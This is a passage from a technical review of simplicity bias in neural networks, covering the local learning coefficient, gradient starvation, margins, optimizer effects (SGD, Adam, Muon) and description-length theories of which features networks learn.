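The proportions are also hard to explain with the odds formula. At n = 200,000, a gap of 1 in the LLC gives odds of 200,000 to 1. A split of 69 to 31 requires a gap of about 0.07, or omitted terms that almost exactly cancel a larger gap. It seems more likely that different training runs reach different solutions and stay there. The LLC predicted which way the proportions would move, but not their values.

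In another experiment, Wang and Murfet changed the weight of repeated phrases in a small language model's training loss. Giving these phrases no weight almost entirely prevented the model from developing attention heads that copy earlier text, and giving them more weight made the heads form sooner. The result supports using susceptibilities to find relevant data, but the experiment did not involve a choice between two equally good solutions.

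### From the posterior to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorem describes Bayesian learning as the number of examples grows, while SGD updates a single set of weights on a fixed dataset. Wang and Murfet call the link between the two a hypothesis. Two other papers from 2026 examine why training on fixed data might move towards a lower LLC.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies Langevin dynamics, an idealized form of training in which random noise of equal strength in every direction keeps the weights moving. When the learning rate is very small, weights that start at zero loss stay very close to it but can drift along the set of zero-loss solutions.

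For example, the loss L = w₁⁴w₂² is zero on both axes. Solutions with w₂ = 0 have λ = 1/2, and solutions with w₁ = 0 have λ = 1/4. Suppose the weights start at w₂ = 0 with w₁ positive. Noise keeps pushing w₂ slightly away from zero, so the loss is slightly positive, and training can lower it by shrinking w₁. If β is 1 divided by the learning rate, the average of βL settles at 1/2 for any w₁. The slope of L with respect to w₁ is 4L/w₁, so w₁ moves towards zero at an average rate of

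β × 4L/w₁ = 2/w₁

The pull gets stronger as w₁ shrinks. Once w₁ reaches zero, the weights stay among the solutions with λ = 1/4. For the loss (w₁w₂)², both lines of solutions have the same λ, and the weights drift to the point where the lines cross, then stop.

This mechanism is plausible, but Larsson has not proved that the full process converges to this limit. The analysis also requires equally strong noise in all directions and a smooth (analytic) loss, which excludes ReLU networks. In SGD with squared error, the noise disappears once the network fits every label exactly, so the drift would stop. Even under ideal conditions, the weights can reach only solutions connected to their starting point by a continuous path of zero loss.

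Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, also consider which regions training can reach. They model late training with large batches as slow diffusion through a porous material. After a long run, the weights follow a version of the posterior that depends on how accessible each region is. If they are right, the LLC alone is not enough to predict which solution training finds.

Cullen and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to predict new ones correctly. They trained a network with squared hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The LLC, which they estimated from training data only, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. They interpret this as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing solution with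 a lower LLC.

Their theoretical formulas do not support this ranking. For a network with K hidden units and numbers modulo p, the formulas give an LLC of no more than pK/2 for the memorizing solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalizing solution. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, so the generalizing solution has the higher value. The two values are not really comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden weights as fixed and counts only the output weights. A generalizing solution could also have a lower LLC if it used fewer distinct hidden units.

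The evidence for a falling LLC therefore comes from the measured curves. They show that the LLC and generalization change together, but weight decay could cause both changes. Cullen and colleagues also leave open how the posterior's concentration on certain solutions relates to the path SGD takes.

### Flat directions that change the output on unseen inputs

When the LLC is calculated from the training loss, every direction in which that loss stays flat lowers the LLC in the same way. Some of these directions, such as the rescaling of a ReLU unit, leave the network's output unchanged on all inputs, while others change it only on inputs outside the training set.

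In the four-bit example, moving from x₁ through the blends to the parity keeps the training loss at zero but reverses the output on every conflict input. In the wide network with fixed hidden weights, the labels constrain only eight combinations of the sixteen coefficients, so the LLC is 8/2 = 4 at x₁, the parity and every blend. The kernel calculation favoured x₁ because of the coefficients' prior variances, and the prior affects the free energy only through the omitted terms.

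The LLC can miss a preference even when the parity takes more weights to build. Consider a tiny network

f(x) = u x₁ + pqr x₂x₃x₄

in which x₁ needs one weight and the parity needs the product of three. The network fits the training data when u + pqr = 1. This is a single constraint, so λ = 1/2 at both x₁ and the parity. But if we draw all four weights uniformly between −1 and 1 and keep the networks that fit almost exactly, about 97% of them follow x₁ on the conflict inputs, because a product of three such numbers is rarely above 1/2. Repeating the training inputs a million times would not change this share. The volume of weights strongly favours x₁, but the LLC does not show it.

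In larger networks, the two solutions can have different LLCs, as they did for the bracket rules. Even then, a change in the LLC does not show which behaviour changed. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) similarly argues that geometric measurements alone are not enough to identify which computation a change reflects.

Li and colleagues found that trained networks can change in this way with little effect on ordinary inputs. They forced every attention head to attend equally to all earlier positions in the string. This lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed the answers to conflict strings, towards Nested in some networks and away from it in others. Some one-layer networks without weight decay also classified conflict strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have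 used this shortcut on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer on half of the strings they should reject, so its effect was visible only on strings unlike those in training.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, traces the problem to the standard theorems' assumption that all inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. He derives a limit on the errors of Bayesian learning without this assumption. The limit depends on the volume of weights whose outputs match those of a chosen solution within some tolerance on every possible input, instead of the volume of weights with low average training loss.

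This volume does distinguish the two features in the tiny network. With a tolerance of 0.1, about 2% of all weight settings match x₁ on all sixteen inputs, while only about 0.0002% match the parity. The volume is much closer to the function prior P(f) than to the LLC, and like P(f) it is hard to measure in a large network. It also depends on which inputs count as possible, so researchers would have to include the conflict inputs to predict behaviour on them.

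## How the loss, the optimizer and the order of learning change the choice

The function prior describes a network before training, and the learning coefficient describes a solution after training. A fixed kernel describes training itself, but only if features keep the same strengths throughout. What an ordinary network has already learned changes what it learns next. The loss function, the size of the starting weights and the optimizer can therefore all affect which feature the network relies on when two features each predict the labels perfectly.

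### How one feature starves another

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the network's output (its logit) multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. Each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

1/(1 + e^m)

This error signal is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.0025 at m = 6, so an example the network already classifies confidently has almost no further effect on the weights.

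Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, argue that this is a leading reason why networks ignore useful features. Suppose two features both predict every label and contribute z₁ and z₂ to the margin, and z₁ grows ten times as fast as z₂ for the same error signal. Starting from zero, training goes as follows:

| Time | z₂ without the first feature | z₁ with both | z₂ with both | Error signal with both |
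|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.07 | 0.21 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 4.24 | 0.42 | 0.0093 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 6.36 | 0.64 | 0.0009 |

The second feature would reach 4.57 by itself. It reaches only 0.64 alongside the first feature, because the first is faster and has already removed most of the error.

In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When the clouds were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. It did not learn a curved boundary, which would have been much farther from the points, even with longer training, weight decay, dropout or the Adam optimizer.

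They also proved a version of the effect for very wide networks with a fixed kernel. If two features overlap on the same examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. However, at most one feature in the theorem can predict every label, because the theorem defines features as orthogonal patterns across the training examples. A feature that predicts every label is positive on every example once we multiply it by the label, and two all-positive patterns cannot be orthogonal.

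The theorem therefore does not cover the four-bit example, where the loss makes no difference if the kernel is fixed. By symmetry, all eight training inputs have the same margin at every step, so cross-entropy and squared error move the weights in the same direction. The ratio of x₁ to the parity is about 17 to 1 with either loss. Starvation explains why the slower feature stays small, but it does not determine which feature is slower.

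As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues replace weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. The penalty stops the margins from growing, so the error signal does not vanish. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label on 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, which limited accuracy to 75%. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

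The penalized network had still learned the colour. On coloured images with no digit, its predictions followed colour as consistently as the ordinary network's did. When a digit was present, its shape outweighed the colour. The result shows that changing the loss can shift which feature a network relies on. Because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test images, it does not show that one could find the right change without knowing which feature to avoid.

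### Margins and the cost of weights

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain the same penalty differently. They point out that the starvation theory's assumptions fail in a simple linear example where the penalty still works. Their explanation starts from the known result that gradient descent on a linear model with cross-entropy loss approaches the max-margin solution if such a model can classify all the training data correctly. This solution has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

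This margin depends on the size of the weights, so it favours features with a large amplitude. It differs from the distance between the boundary and the data in input space, which the networks in Shah and colleagues' slab experiments failed to maximize. A network with hidden layers can have a large weight-dependent margin even when its boundary is close to the data.

In Puli and colleagues' example, the input is

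x = (Bz, y, noise)

where y is the label, z is a shortcut that agrees with it on 90% of training examples, and B makes the shortcut larger. With B = 10, 298 noise coordinates and 1,000 examples, a linear model fitted the training set perfectly but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was usually wrong. A weight of 1 on the second coordinate would have classified everything correctly.

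This happens because the shortcut needs only small weights, and the model can memorize the exceptions through the noise. Suppose there are 1,000 noise coordinates and only 10 exceptions among 1,000 examples. A weight of 0.3 on the shortcut contributes 3 to the margin of most examples and −3 to that of the exceptions. Noise weights with a total squared size of 0.25 can add about 5 to the margin of each exception while changing the other margins by only about 0.5. The total squared size of the weights is then 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, compared with 1 if the model uses only the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if there are few exceptions, many noise coordinates and a large enough B. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

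They also proved that a linear model with fewer weights than examples must use only the perfect feature if it has the same margin on every example. They therefore tested four losses that discourage large margins, including spectral decoupling. On photographs of birds, these losses raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 70.8% with ordinary training to between 75.9% and 80.5%.

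Lim and colleagues found that controlling the margins does not always remove the preference, even with imperfect shortcuts. Equal margins do not help at all when both features predict the label perfectly, because every blend in the four-bit example has a margin of exactly 1 on every training input.

### One component at a time

A network with two layers of weights can learn in stages, even if it has no nonlinear units. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, present the standard derivation for squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The correlations between inputs and outputs split into components, each with a strength s. If σ is how much of a component the network has learned, then

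dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The factor σ appears because the network's function is the product of two layers. The gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so learning is slow while both are small. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ(0) − 1) e^(−2st))

with a long wait followed by a quick rise. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the waiting time is proportional to 1/s.

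For two components with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at σ = 0.001, the network has learned over 99.9% of the first and 5% of the second by t = 2. A single layer starting from zero would have learned 86% of each by then.

Training corrects a separate error for each of these components, but two features that each predict the label perfectly share one error. In the earlier linear example, the two inputs are 2y and y, and a single layer trained from zero makes them contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the output. Suppose each weight is instead a product of two weights, and each product starts at 0.001. Both products grow exponentially while the error lasts, but the exponent for the larger input is always twice as big. When the error is gone, the first product has grown by a factor of 489 and the second by only √489, or about 22, so the contributions are 0.98 and 0.02.

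The data and the functions the model can compute are the same in both cases. Adding a second layer of weights and starting with small weights turns a moderate preference for the larger input into almost complete reliance on it. Starting the products at one millionth would reduce the smaller input's share to less than a tenth of a percent. If the two inputs were equally large, their contributions would keep their starting ratio, so the random starting weights would determine how much the model relies on each. That would fit Shah and colleagues' runs on equally complex slabs.

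### Which features survive to the end

A network may not end up relying on the feature it learns first, because it could add other features later. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove that in some cases the network never adds them. In their data, only one coordinate can separate the classes with a single threshold, but at least one other can separate them completely with a nonlinear boundary. All coordinates are independent given the label.

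The theorem concerns an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with cross-entropy loss from starting weights that allow the hidden units to change substantially. If gradient descent converges, only two kinds of hidden unit remain, and both respond to the linear coordinate alone, no matter how many complex coordinates there are. The theorem follows from an earlier result that training such a network leads to the largest margin achievable by distributing a fixed amount of weight among all possible hidden units.

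The theorem also depends on amplitude, since it requires the linear coordinate to be at least 1 in size, on a scale where the complex coordinates include the values −1, 0 and 1. For networks with a nearly fixed kernel, Morwani and colleagues proved a weaker result about a more specialized dataset, in which the linear coordinate must be at least 7. In that result, the predicted label follows the linear coordinate, but the size of the output may still depend on the other coordinates.

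They looked for the same pattern in photographs by training small networks on the 2,048 numbers that a pretrained image network computes for each picture. They then mixed pairs of images, taking a few directions from one and everything else from the other. When the first image supplied only three directions, predictions on the bird photographs matched its label 91.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% for unmixed images. Another network, trained without those directions, still classified the birds accurately, so the first network had not used all the useful information. The method does not show whether the three directions represent the bird, the background or both.

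Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, follow the hidden units through training from very small weights. At first, the outputs are close to zero, so the error signal is the same size for every example and the hidden units do not affect one another. Each unit's growth depends on the function

G(v) = average of y × ReLU(v · x)

where v is the direction of its incoming weights. G is large when the unit is active mainly on examples of one class. The units that grow fastest are those that turn towards the directions where G is largest in absolute value, and they soon dominate the output. There may be only a few such directions, however many hidden units the network has.

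The four-bit example is small enough that G can be calculated by hand, with a fifth input fixed at 1 so that units can have biases. The absolute value of G is largest, at 0.71, for units that weight x₁ and the constant equally and ignore the other three bits. Every unit that matters early in training should therefore respond only to x₁. Such units can fit all the labels, which leaves little error from which to learn the parity. This suggests that *a* will be very close to 1, higher than the 0.943 from the kernel calculation.

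To show that the early features can also be the final ones, Tsoy and Konstantinov studied data in four clusters that no straight line can separate, with opposite clusters sharing a label. They proved that the trained network ends up with hidden units along the four cluster directions and that any other hidden units are negligibly small. The proof assumes that a network with only four hidden units behaves this way, which they checked in simulations.

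They also trained an image network on digits stacked on CIFAR-10 photographs, always pairing each of the ten digits with one photograph class. At several stages, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's last-layer activations to recover the photograph's class when the digit was random. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. It then fell by about 8 points between the 64th and 256th passes through the data. With no penalty on the classifier's weights, the accuracy did not fall, but the weights had to become much larger, which suggests that the information about the photograph had become fainter but had not disappeared.

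### Adam and the size of the gradient

These results all concern gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam instead divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Without averaging over past steps, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to set the direction.

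Sign descent removes much of the early advantage of an easy feature. In Shah and colleagues' theorem, the push towards the slab was tiny because the contributions of different examples nearly cancelled. Sign descent uses only the sign of what remains, not its size. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar problem with one linear coordinate, one coordinate shaped like a 3-slab, and normally distributed noise in both. It proves that gradient descent aligns all hidden units with the linear coordinate, while sign descent makes a fraction of them respond equally to both coordinates, so the decision boundary bends.

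The theorem uses a loss whose error signal never shrinks, so starvation cannot cause the difference. The noise also means that neither coordinate is label-perfect and that the best possible classifier uses both. The example with inputs 2y and y shows that the optimizer matters for label-perfect features as well:

| Training from zero or very small weights | Contribution of 2y | Contribution of y | Output on the conflict input (2, −1) |
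|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one layer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gradient descent, two layers | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Sign descent, one or two layers | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Sign descent gives both inputs the same weight, one third, so their contributions differ only because one input is twice as large. No other fit has a smaller largest weight. Similarly, in classification, Adam drives linear models towards a max-margin solution that limits the largest weight, while gradient descent drives them towards one that limits the sum of the squared weights.

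Vasudeva and colleagues compared ordinary Adam with SGD on handwritten digits with a small coloured patch in the corner. Zeros had a red patch, and ones and twos had a green one, so both digit and patch predicted every label. They then swapped the colours. The network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the swapped images by the digit, compared with 86% for the network trained with Adam.

Adam made less difference when digits were the easy feature. In the stacked images, again used here, the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always did. Accuracy on the worst group of images, those where digit and vehicle disagreed, was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks still followed the digit on most of them. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised the figures to 71.0% and 84.7%, so both networks had already learned a good deal about the vehicles without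 using it.

Adam does not always weaken the bias. It made no difference on the crescent-shaped clouds, and Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the linear coordinate with all three optimizers tested.

### Muon and the order of components

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients, splits the result into perpendicular components and sets each component's strength to 1. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified version, spectral gradient descent. In a linear model, this version learns all the components at the same rate, while ordinary gradient descent learns the strong ones faster. They found a matching effect on images of digits whose colour agreed with the label 99% of the time. Muon's performance on the mismatched images improved much earlier in training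 than that of two comparable optimizers.

In the linear model, however, only one function fits best, so both methods end at the same solution and the optimizer affects the result only if training stops early. When many functions fit equally well, different training paths can end at different solutions.

In the two-layer linear network, spectral gradient descent replaces the S-shaped curves with

σ(t) = min(t², s)

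so all components start growing at once, and the time to finish one is √s. With strengths 4 and 1, the weaker component is complete at t = 1 and the stronger at t = 2, which reverses the order under gradient descent.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested what this means when two features each predict the label perfectly. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one lit pixel whose position encoded the same digit. They trained a small convolutional network on these images with each optimizer, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The conflict images paired a digit with the pixel for the next lower digit.

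By the end of training, the network trained with SGD classified more of the conflict images by the digit than by the pixel, while the network trained with Muon did the opposite. The SGD result remained stable when training lasted 100 passes through the data instead of 10. A linear classifier could recover both the digit and the pixel perfectly from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned both features but weighted them differently.

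The researchers then varied the pixel's brightness and compared each network's best accuracy during training on digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was dim, and Muon did better when it was bright. The pattern was similar when the pixel appeared in only 90% or 95% of the training images. In those cases, they had to measure accuracy on conflict images because all the networks classified plain digits almost perfectly.

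Their explanation is that SGD concentrates on whichever feature is stronger, which is the digit when the pixel is dim and the pixel when it is bright. Muon learns both together, which helps when the pixel is the stronger feature and hurts when it is the weaker. This would also reconcile their results with those for Adam. In the experiment with coloured patches, SGD relied on the patch more than Adam did, as expected if the patch was the stronger feature. With the single pixel, both Adam and Muon could do worse than SGD.

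The match between theory and experiment is only qualitative. The researchers assumed strength curves for the two features instead of measuring them in the network, converted the curves into predicted shares, and compared their shapes with the measured accuracies. Learning both features at the same rate also does not explain why Muon came to favour the pixel instead of using the two equally. The settings for Muon include weight decay and those for SGD do not mention it, which might account for part of the difference.

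SGD had an advantage on two other tasks because the features had something in common. In one, a linear network translated seven input formats into seven output formats but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. SGD found a shared representation that worked for all 49, while spectral gradient descent fitted the 14 pairings separately. In the other, small Transformers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, unlike those trained with Muon or Adam.

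The second result, SGD's advantage, disappeared when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, normalized the signals within layers or added ordinary hidden layers to the Transformer. Presenting the steps in a planned order did not help Muon. Starting to train the weights one group at a time helped a variant of Adam, which supports the idea that the order of learning matters.

### What a change of winner rules out

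In the digit-and-pixel experiment, both optimizers trained the same architecture on the same images, with starting weights drawn from the same distribution, so the posterior P(f)/P(S) gives the same odds of following the digit for both. If SGD usually produces networks that follow the digit and Muon usually produces networks that follow the pixel, those odds can be right for at most one of them. The learning coefficients of the two solutions don't depend on the optimizer either. Mingard and colleagues found only small optimizer effects, but they did not test conflict inputs.

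The kernel calculation assumes gradient descent. With inputs 2y and y, changing only the optimizer lowered the output on the conflict input from 0.60 to 0.33, so each optimizer needs its own calculation.

Theories that leave out the optimizer may still be accurate when one feature is far easier to learn than the other, as with the linear coordinate and the slabs. They are least reliable when the features are close in strength. Calculating the pixel brightness at which SGD and Muon do equally well would be a good test for a more complete theory. Dragutinović and colleagues' account predicts that this crossover exists but not where it is.

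## Description length and the difficulty of defining simplicity

Changing the optimizer can change which feature a network uses, so a theory must either model each training procedure or measure its effects. Compression theory makes it possible to measure them. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A complex feature takes more bits to describe, so it shortens the total description only if it saves even more bits elsewhere. If we can count these bits, we can predict when a network should switch from a simple feature to a more accurate one.

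### The two-part code

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain description length with a sender and a receiver. Both have the inputs, but only the sender has the labels. With two equally common classes, sending the labels directly takes 1 bit each. The sender can instead transmit a model that predicts labels from inputs, then encode each label using −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that label. A label with p = 0.9 takes 0.15 bits and one with p = 0.01 takes 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes add many bits to the message.

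The total for N examples is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits for the model and D is the average number of bits per label given the model. This is a two-part code, and the minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total. Apart from the unit, the second part is the usual cross-entropy loss. Ordinary training lowers this part explicitly. The compression theory of simplicity bias adds the hypothesis that trained networks also behave as if they had to pay for L.

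### When a costlier feature takes over

Suppose feature 1 is cheap but less accurate, and feature 2 costs more but predicts the labels better. Their totals are equal when L₁ + N D₁ = L₂ + N D₂, which gives

N* = (L₂ − L₁)/(D₁ − D₂)

If the second feature takes 600 more bits to describe but saves 0.05 bits per example, N* is 12,000. The total description is 100 bits shorter with the first feature at 10,000 examples, and 400 bits shorter with the second at 20,000. The free-energy formula of singular learning theory contains a similar tradeoff, but its complexity term grows with log n.

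The number of bits saved by a feature that predicts every label depends on how often the simpler feature fails. If the simpler feature agrees with the label on 75% of examples, encoding the labels still takes 0.81 bits per label. If it agrees on 90%, encoding them takes 0.47 bits per label, and the feature that predicts every label would need about 1.7 times as many examples to displace it.

When both features predict every label, D₁ and D₂ are both zero, so the feature with the shorter description gives the shorter total description at every N. The theory therefore predicts that a network in the four-bit example will use x₁ however many times the training inputs repeat, as long as x₁ has a shorter description than the parity. It does not predict the size of the coefficient *a*, because under the theory the network uses only one feature.

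This all-or-nothing prediction fits the experiments with linear and slab features better than those with brackets, where different Transformers learned different rules from the same data. One could make the theory probabilistic by weighting each rule by 2^(−L). A split of 69 to 31, roughly what Wang and Murfet's original data produced, would then require the two rules to differ in length by only about 1.2 bits.

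### Counting the bits in a feature

An obvious way to measure a slab's description length is to count its cut points. A 7-slab has five more than a linear coordinate, which adds about 50 bits at 10 bits each. In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, the linear coordinate carried no information about the label on 10% of examples, so using it left at least 0.1 bits per label to encode, while using any slab left none. A learner that minimizes total description length should therefore switch from the linear coordinate to a slab by 500 examples, but the networks still relied on the linear coordinate with 40,000. Description length can explain this only if the slab takes at least 4,000 bits more than the linear coordinate to describe for these networks, so the measure has to depend on the network.

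Sending the network's weights doesn't work either. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) calls such direct codes highly inefficient for deep networks, and Blier and Ollivier's figures for the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 show how bad they are:

| Way of sending the labels | Bits |
|---|---|
| directly, with no model | 166,000 |
| network with 32 bits per weight | more than 428 million |
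| compressed network | more than 14 million |
| variational code, which sends weights with limited precision | 89,000 |
| prequential code | 45,300 |

Judged by the results in the second and third rows, no successful image network would count as a good compressor. The prequential code compresses much better because it never sends the weights.

### Prequential coding

In prequential coding, the sender and receiver agree in advance on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. They then proceed as follows:

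1. The sender transmits the first few labels directly.
2. Both train the same network on those labels.
3. The sender encodes the next block of labels using that network's predictions.
4. The receiver decodes the block, and both train a new network on all the labels sent so far.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

The receiver can now train the final network without further information. The transmission therefore contains both the labels and the network. To separate them, Marty and colleagues subtract what the same labels would have cost if the receiver had owned the final network from the start. The remainder is the description length of the network:

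L ≈ Σ (bits for label i when sent − bits for label i under the final network)

In this made-up example, the final network needs 0.1 bits per label:

| Labels in block | Bits per label when sent | Excess over the final network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 800 | 0.10 | 0 |

Encoding the 1,600 labels takes 360 bits, of which 200 describe the network. If the network had needed twice as many examples to reach each level of accuracy, its description would have taken 400 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

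The estimated description length can be far too high if networks trained on the first blocks of data overfit. Blier and Ollivier's best network for CIFAR-10 predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but it took 5,000 examples for its total description length to fall below the number of bits needed to send the labels directly.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues used prequential costs to predict when a network would switch features. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Each image came from one of two environments. In one, high digits were red and low digits green, and in the other the colours were reversed. In some versions of the task, the images also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels whose pattern came from a set specific to the environment.

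In the first scenario, 75% of images came from one environment and there was no informative watermark, so colour predicted 75% of the labels, while the digit's shape predicted all of them. Colour was much easier to learn, so the theory predicts that the network will use colour when it has few examples and shape when it has many.

In the second scenario, shape was the feature with the shorter description. Because 15% of the labels were flipped, shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself because the two environments were equally common. The watermark was also useless by itself, but it identified the environment and therefore how colour related to the label. Together, watermark and colour predicted every label, including the flipped ones. Using them required the network to learn 100 arbitrary patterns, 50 for each environment, and saved about 0.61 bits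 per example compared with using shape alone.

To estimate L for each candidate, the researchers trained small fully connected networks on images with the other cues shuffled. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, since a rough idea of a digit's shape has a shorter description than a precise one. For D, they measured each candidate's loss on ordinary held-out images. They then trained new networks on the full images at many dataset sizes and measured how much these networks relied on each cue by scrambling the cues one at a time.

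The networks switched features in both scenarios, at about the predicted dataset sizes. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes and then fell as the network learned the watermarks. More data therefore made the network depend on a cue that would fail in a new environment. Making colour less predictive in the first scenario led to an earlier switch to shape. Adding watermark patterns in the second delayed the switch away from shape. Across all settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

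This is strong evidence that the trade-off matters, but the correlation alone makes the theory's predictions look more precise than they are. It pools two scenarios, and a difference in switching points between them can raise the correlation even if the predictions within each scenario are rough. The theory also compared candidates that used separate features, so it predicted an abrupt switch from one feature to the other, whereas the real networks changed gradually and used both near the switching point. Neither scenario tested two features that each predict every label. In that case there is no switching point, and the theory can be right or wrong only about which feature has the shorter description.

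### Predicting a choice from ease of learning

Experiments with language models come closer to that test. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a new task) to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, grammatical sentences began with a particular word, such as "often", and had a verb that agreed with its subject. They measured the prequential code length of each feature separately. They then added sentences with the opening word but the wrong verb form, and recorded how many the model needed before it relied on grammar.

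Across 20 pairs of features, language models needed fewer of these sentences when the grammatical feature had a short description length relative to its competitor. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical feature had the shorter description length, models followed it even if the two features always occurred together in training.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 trained with rewards for its outputs instead of labels. When no training prompts separated the two features, the average reward on conflict prompts rose as the intended feature became easier to extract relative to the other. The study covered only a few pairs of features and left out runs in which training had failed.

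These results avoid one kind of circularity, because the researchers measured each feature's description length in one experiment and used it to predict the outcome of another, so the prediction could have failed. But they measured description length with the learner itself, so a short description length doesn't explain why a feature is easy for that learner to learn. Saying that the network used colour because colour had a short description length means that it used colour because a network of this kind learns colour from few examples. The earlier theories are attempts to explain that ease in terms of kernels, weight volumes or gradients.

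A feature's description length also depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the description length of complex features because the network already contains part of what it needs to learn them. Blier and Ollivier found that the same image architecture compressed labels better when they changed its training procedure. One test would be to measure the description lengths of the digit and the pixel separately under SGD and Muon. If ease of learning determines which feature the network prefers, the order of their description lengths should reverse when the network's preference does.

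A larger experiment shows how much the learner matters. The blog post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a project that compared 37 features of text, such as language, formality and the presence of code. The project used an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. For each of 663 pairs of features, it trained classifiers on passages where both features predicted every label, such as Spanish code against English prose, and tested them on Spanish prose and English code. It then assigned each feature a numerical strength so that the difference between two features' strengths matched the classifiers' measured preference between them as closely as possible.

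Feature strengths fitted without a given pair predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time for a fine-tuned language model and 96.5% of the time for linear classifiers trained on the same model's internal activations. Most pairs therefore have a consistent winner. But the two methods produced different feature rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.63, so no single ranking can be fully right for both.

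Some pairs of features did not fit any single ranking. When one class contained confident, happy passages and the other contained hedged, sad ones, the fine-tuned model learned to classify by mood. It learned to classify by confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones were happy. Both cases involved the same two features, so assigning each feature a fixed level of simplicity cannot explain the reversal. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs used neither and gave almost every passage the same label. The write-up gives about an 80% chance that its overall account is right and a greater than 50% chance that at least one of its conclusions is wrong.

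### Why the coding language matters

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a function's shortest program, does not depend on a learner, but it does depend on the programming language. A program in language B also runs in language A if we put an interpreter for B in front of it, so

K_A(f) ≤ K_B(f) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter. Since c is the same for every f, the choice of language hardly matters for very long programs. For short ones it can decide everything. If c is 1,000 bits in both directions, a gap of 600 bits in one language can reverse in the other. In the four-bit example, listing a function's sixteen outputs takes only 16 bits, so the constant can be larger than any difference between functions.

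Renaming the bits shows the problem without any programs. Define four new bits

u₁ = x₂x₃x₄, u₂ = x₁x₂, u₃ = x₂x₃, u₄ = x₃

Each setting of the x bits gives a different setting of the u bits, so no information is lost. In the new description, the old parity is the single bit u₁, and the old single bit x₁ is the parity u₂u₃u₄, because x₂ and x₃ cancel in the product. The training condition x₁x₂x₃x₄ = 1 becomes u₁u₂u₃u₄ = 1. The problem therefore has the same form, with the simple and complex features swapped.

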